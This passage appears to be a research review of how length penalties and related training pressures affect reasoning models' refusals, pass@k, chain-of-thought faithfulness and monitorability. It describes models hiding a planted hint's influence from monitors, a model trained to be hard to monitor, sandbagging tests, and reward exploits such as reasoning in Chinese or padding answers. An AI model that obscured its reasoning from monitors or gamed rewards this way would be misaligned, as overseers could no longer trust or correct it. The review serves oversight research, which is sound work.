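Mathematics scores are weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. Arora and Zanette's penalised 1.5B model lost about 6 points more than their control on logic puzzles, and general-knowledge scores were lower after training with the direct novelty bonus that Punjwani and Goldblum tested. A broad test should also cover behaviour with no right answer, such as how the model refuses a request.

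The MATS team tested refusals on 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception. Compared with training at α = 0, the penalty raised the share of curt refusals by about 5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, 8 for the 7B DeepSeek model and 3 for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. Refusals that gave a reason became less common. The share of requests the models complied with changed only slightly, and the direction varied by model, so a test that recorded only whether the model refused would have missed most of the effect.

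A language model compared the final answers that Qwen3-4B gave in 100 real user conversations when trained with and without the penalty. It found little difference in false claims, confusion, tone or the amount of information. That rules out a large change but not a small one, because a rise from 10% to 15% in the share of answers with a false claim would be about one standard error.

### Pass@k against the control

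Average accuracy can stay the same while the model solves a narrower range of problems. DLER's 7B model matched the original model on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem but solved fewer problems with sixteen. A developer should therefore also compare pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, using the same temperature and token limit for the control and the trained model. A successful novelty bonus should raise the trained model's pass@k above the control's.

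Arora and Zanette report an "average pass rate@k", which could be mistaken for pass@k. It is the average accuracy over k answers, with k set to 1 on GSM8K, 3 on MATH500 and 10 on AIME. A problem the model solves in two of ten attempts counts as 0.2 in this average but as 1 in pass@10. Their figures therefore can't show whether the penalty reduced the range of problems the model can solve.

To estimate how much results vary by chance, the developer can also sample 64 answers per problem from the control and split them into two sets of 32. Suppose the first set contains a correct answer to 70 of 100 problems, and the second set has no correct answer to 6 of those 70. If the penalised model fails on 7 of the 70 with 32 attempts at each, the loss is about what chance alone would produce. If it fails on 20, it has probably lost some ability.

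### Planted hints

The remaining tests examine the chain of thought. A common one plants a hint in a question and checks whether the model discloses that it used the hint:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B.
3. Keep the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option.
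4. Count how often the chain of thought discloses the hint's influence.

Researchers call the result a measure of faithfulness, or how well the chain of thought reflects the real basis of the answer. The MATS team ran the test with several kinds of hint on 5,000 questions from MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects. They counted a chain of thought as faithful only if it used the hint as a reason for the answer. The share of faithful responses rose with stronger penalties and more training steps for both Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B.

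They also asked the models afterwards whether the hint had been a significant input. To cancel out any bias towards answering yes, they asked again with the question reversed. When the original chain of thought had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely than the original model to report using it. This was still true when both models answered about the same chain of thought, written by the original model.

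Arora and Zanette had reported the opposite, that length penalties make models less faithful. Their test searched the chain of thought for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so it measured whether the model mentioned the hint. The MATS team checked for a statement that the answer depended on the hint. A response that mentions the professor's opinion, states that it will be ignored and then gives the professor's option as the answer would pass the word search but fail the MATS team's stricter test.

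With invented figures for 100 switched answers, both findings can be true at once:

| The chain of thought | Original model | Penalised model |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the hint as a reason | 30 | 40 |
| Mentions the hint but claims to ignore it | 35 | 15 |
| Never mentions the hint | 35 | 45 |

Mentions fall from 65 to 55, while statements of dependence rise from 30 to 40. The MATS team found this kind of divergence when they applied both measures to Arora and Zanette's trained models. The word search results stayed within the original margins of error for all but one model, but statements of dependence became more common as the penalty grew.

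The rates also varied greatly depending on whether the hint was at the start, middle or end of the prompt. The MATS team could reproduce the earlier figures only after trying different positions. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without the exact prompt.

### What the hint results leave unexplained

Faithfulness may have risen only because shorter answers were already more faithful before training and the penalty made the model write more of them. The MATS team tested this by calculating how often the original model would be faithful if its answers had the trained model's lengths. Suppose the original model is faithful in 50% of short answers and 30% of long ones, and writes equal numbers of each, for an average of 40%. If the trained model writes 80% short answers, the change in length alone would raise the average to 46%. If the trained model's actual rate is 55%, length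 explains 6 of the 15 points and leaves 9 unexplained.

In the real data, this method left about 59% of the increase unexplained for the most heavily penalised Qwen3-4B. The team also looked for a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to faithfulness, but found no reliable one. The evidence on backtracking was also unclear. Among answers of similar length, those with more backtracking were more often faithful, but training with the penalty made the model backtrack less per token.

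Another possibility is that the two models switched their answers on different questions. If the penalised model switches mainly on questions where it has no other argument for the new answer, it will cite the hint more often without having become more open. Comparing only the questions on which both models switched would test this.

The MATS control found that penalised models disclosed more than their length predicted, but an experiment described by NeuronFeed, a news site, found the opposite. In the shortest chains of thought, the detection of hints fell from 60% to 48% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 69% to 49% for a 14-billion-parameter one. To control for length, the researchers deleted random sentences from full chains of thought until they were as short as the compressed ones. The compressed chains mentioned the hints far less often than the randomly shortened ones.

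### Measuring monitorability

Some models switch to the hinted option by chance, and their chains of thought are right not to mention the hint. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, developed a score at OpenAI that allows for this. They give the chain of thought to a monitor, which is another language model that tries to detect some property of the first model's behaviour. The basic score is

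g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor detects, and the true negative rate is the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25.

The developer can't know which individual answers a hint caused, but can calculate the minimum share. Suppose the model picks the hinted option 10% of the time without the hint and 60% with it. Then at least 50 of every 60 hinted answers given with the hint, or 83%, must be due to it. If the monitor flags 65% of all those 60 answers, its adjusted true positive rate is 0.65/0.83 = 0.78. If it also clears 96% of the other cases, both with and without the hint, its score is 0.78 × 0.96 = 0.75.

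Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) used this score in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* to compare three kinds of length pressure: a truncation limit, L1's requested lengths, and a reward for being shorter than other answers to the same problem. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think on 2,223 competition problems and tested L1 at budgets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, for a total of 15 settings.

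One test for sycophancy gave the model information about a user's views and measured whether its advice shifted to match them. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with chains of thought up to 70% shorter. The shortest chains of thought still tended to begin by describing the user.

The other test added misleading remarks to medical questions, such as a claim that most doctors choose a particular wrong answer. Most scores fell by 0.1 or less, but at L1's 512-token budget they fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B. The drop depended more on how far training had compressed the chain of thought than on its final length. Olmo3 at the 512-token budget wrote longer chains of thought than Qwen3-8B trained with truncation, but it scored 0.49 while Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

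The models hid the influence in different ways. At the smallest budget, the monitor judged that Qwen3-8B's reasoning had ignored the remark in 40% of the answers that followed it, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the remark but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion reached on medical grounds, and the share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%.

That last change is hard to reconcile with the MATS results, because a chain of thought that presents the hint only as confirmation doesn't state that the answer depends on it. The experiments use different questions and hints, and L1 also sets how long the model thinks during the test, while the MATS models chose their own length. Running both tests on both sets of models would show which difference is responsible.

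Two earlier experiments that Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite also had mixed results. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability, although their models learned to exploit it by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because word counters rely on spaces and Chinese text has none. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that a penalty on long chains of thought reduced monitorability in simple artificial tasks.

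### Predicting the model's other answers

A chain of thought can also help a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a model explains that it diagnosed diabetes because of a high glucose level, the reader can guess its answer for a patient with normal glucose. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured this with three other language models, which predicted answers on related questions with and without seeing the chain of thought. Their measure is

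gain = (accuracy with the chain of thought − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the chain of thought and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10/0.30 = 33%. This gain was significantly lower after training in 11 of the 15 settings, but shortening alone did not determine the result:

| Model and length pressure | Reduction in length | Gain before | Gain after |
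|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, L1 | about 70% | 38.4% | about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, shorter than other answers | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, shorter than other answers | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

Most of the loss came from inconsistent answers. If a model answers the same question differently each time, even a perfect explanation can't make it predictable. On questions about diabetes, the original Olmo3 gave its most common answer 99.4% of the time and based it almost entirely on glucose. After training with L1 at the middle budget, the figure fell to 83.5%. The model still named glucose as the main factor in its chains of thought, but its answers no longer followed it reliably, and the gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

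Consistency is therefore a useful test by itself. The developer samples ten answers to each question and records how often the model gives its most common one. In the 15 settings, changes in consistency correlated more strongly with the gain (a rank correlation of 0.87) than changes in length did (0.46).

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared each trained model with its original version, not with a control trained only on correctness. Training on a few thousand competition problems might make a model less consistent on medical records even without a length penalty, so it's unclear how much of the damage the penalty caused.

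### Monitorability in larger models

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations that cover cheating, sabotage, bias and sycophancy as well as ordinary problem-solving. Models that thought for longer were generally easier to monitor, and a monitor that saw only the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and final answers. Monitorability scores varied by task, however, and were very low on Scruples, which asks the model to judge real personal disputes and tests whether it sides with the user.

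Guan and colleagues also followed two large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Average monitorability rose early in both and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable dip midway through the Codex Max run. These changes largely tracked the number of tokens the models used for thinking.

For o3, monitorability fell on three of the simpler tests. Two of them plant hints in the GPQA and DAFT question sets, and scores there likely fell because o3 used fewer thinking tokens as training went on. The third tests for sandbagging, or deliberately answering badly, by telling the model that it won't be deployed if it shows dangerous knowledge. By the end of training, this warning had almost no effect on o3's answers, which left the monitor little to detect, so the lower score may reflect noise rather than a less open chain of thought.

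Neither run isolates the effect of a length penalty, because OpenAI did not train a matching model without one. Still, the link between longer reasoning and better monitoring is a reason to be careful with length penalties. Guan and colleagues warn that a length penalty could teach a model to drop any information it doesn't need for the final answer, and the influence of a hint is information of that kind.

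Guan and colleagues deliberately trained a model about the size of o4-mini to be hard to monitor, by rewarding chains of thought that made its later actions hard to predict. The results show what a developer might look for. At first, monitorability fell mainly because the model wrote much less. Then the length levelled off but monitorability kept falling, and some chains of thought were reduced to a single filler word such as "Weasel". Plotting monitorability per token separated the two stages. This ratio rose while the text was shrinking and fell once the remaining text became less informative.

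When a chain of thought is too short to judge, the developer can ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used the hint, and let the monitor read the reasoning that follows. OpenAI found that this generally helped, especially for models that had thought only briefly. Showing the monitor only the model's reply to the question helped less.

### Text that no one can read

A chain of thought could also become shorthand that the model can use but nobody else can follow. A team in the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, another mentorship programme for AI safety research, deliberately tried to produce such shorthand. They trained the 1.5B and 7B DeepSeek models with GRPO and had another language model rate the readability of the results from 0 to 100.

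Their length experiments used L1's exact-length reward on the 7B model, with a penalty of 0.002 per token, almost seven times what Aggarwal and Welleck used. When the requested length was always 50 tokens, the model learned over about 30,000 problems to write almost exactly that many, but it mostly stopped doing useful reasoning and guessed the answer. With this penalty, the 220 extra tokens in a 270-token answer reduce the reward by 0.44, so a guess that is right 45% of the time gets a higher average reward than reasoning that is right 85% of the time.

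Gentler versions kept more of the reasoning. After 8,000 problems, some requesting 10 tokens and others 500, the model used about 270 tokens when asked for 10 and was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% when asked for 500. It sometimes invented a second problem to fill the 500 tokens. In another run, the team gradually lowered the requested length and allowed a margin of 50 tokens. Answers shrank to about 180 tokens, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The remaining reasoning was sometimes incoherent but generally readable. The team found no good example of compressed reasoning that was unreadable and still worked.

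Pressure towards unusual text was more likely to produce nonsense. On grade-school problems, the team sampled at a temperature of 1.5 and added a bonus for entropy. In several runs, accuracy held steady or improved while the models inserted more and more stray words, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", which recurred in separate runs. Stray words were rare without the bonus or at a temperature of 1.3. On a larger and harder set of problems, they appeared at 1.5 even without the bonus, and some remained when the team later sampled at a normal temperature. The reasoning between them stayed clear, so the model seems to have learned to ignore them.

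The team also rewarded divergence from a reference model, measured by how far the token probabilities had moved. Developers normally penalise this divergence to keep training stable. The model trained with this reward often solved the problem in plain language and then added hundreds of repeated punctuation marks. This is the same exploit as adding random text to a correct answer to earn a novelty bonus. At a low temperature of 0.3, models trained with the same kind of reward often stayed readable throughout.

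A readability score can't show whether unreadable text helps a model reach its answer. One test is to delete the text, let the model continue from what is left, and see whether accuracy falls. When Jose (2025) did this with unreadable passages from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on various questions was much lower, which suggests that such text sometimes helps. But the deletion also leaves the model with a text unlike anything it would normally write, and that alone could cause errors. A fairer comparison would delete the same amount of readable filler from other answers. The SPAR team suggests training two copies of the original model instead, one on the full outputs and one on outputs without the unreadable text, and comparing their accuracy.
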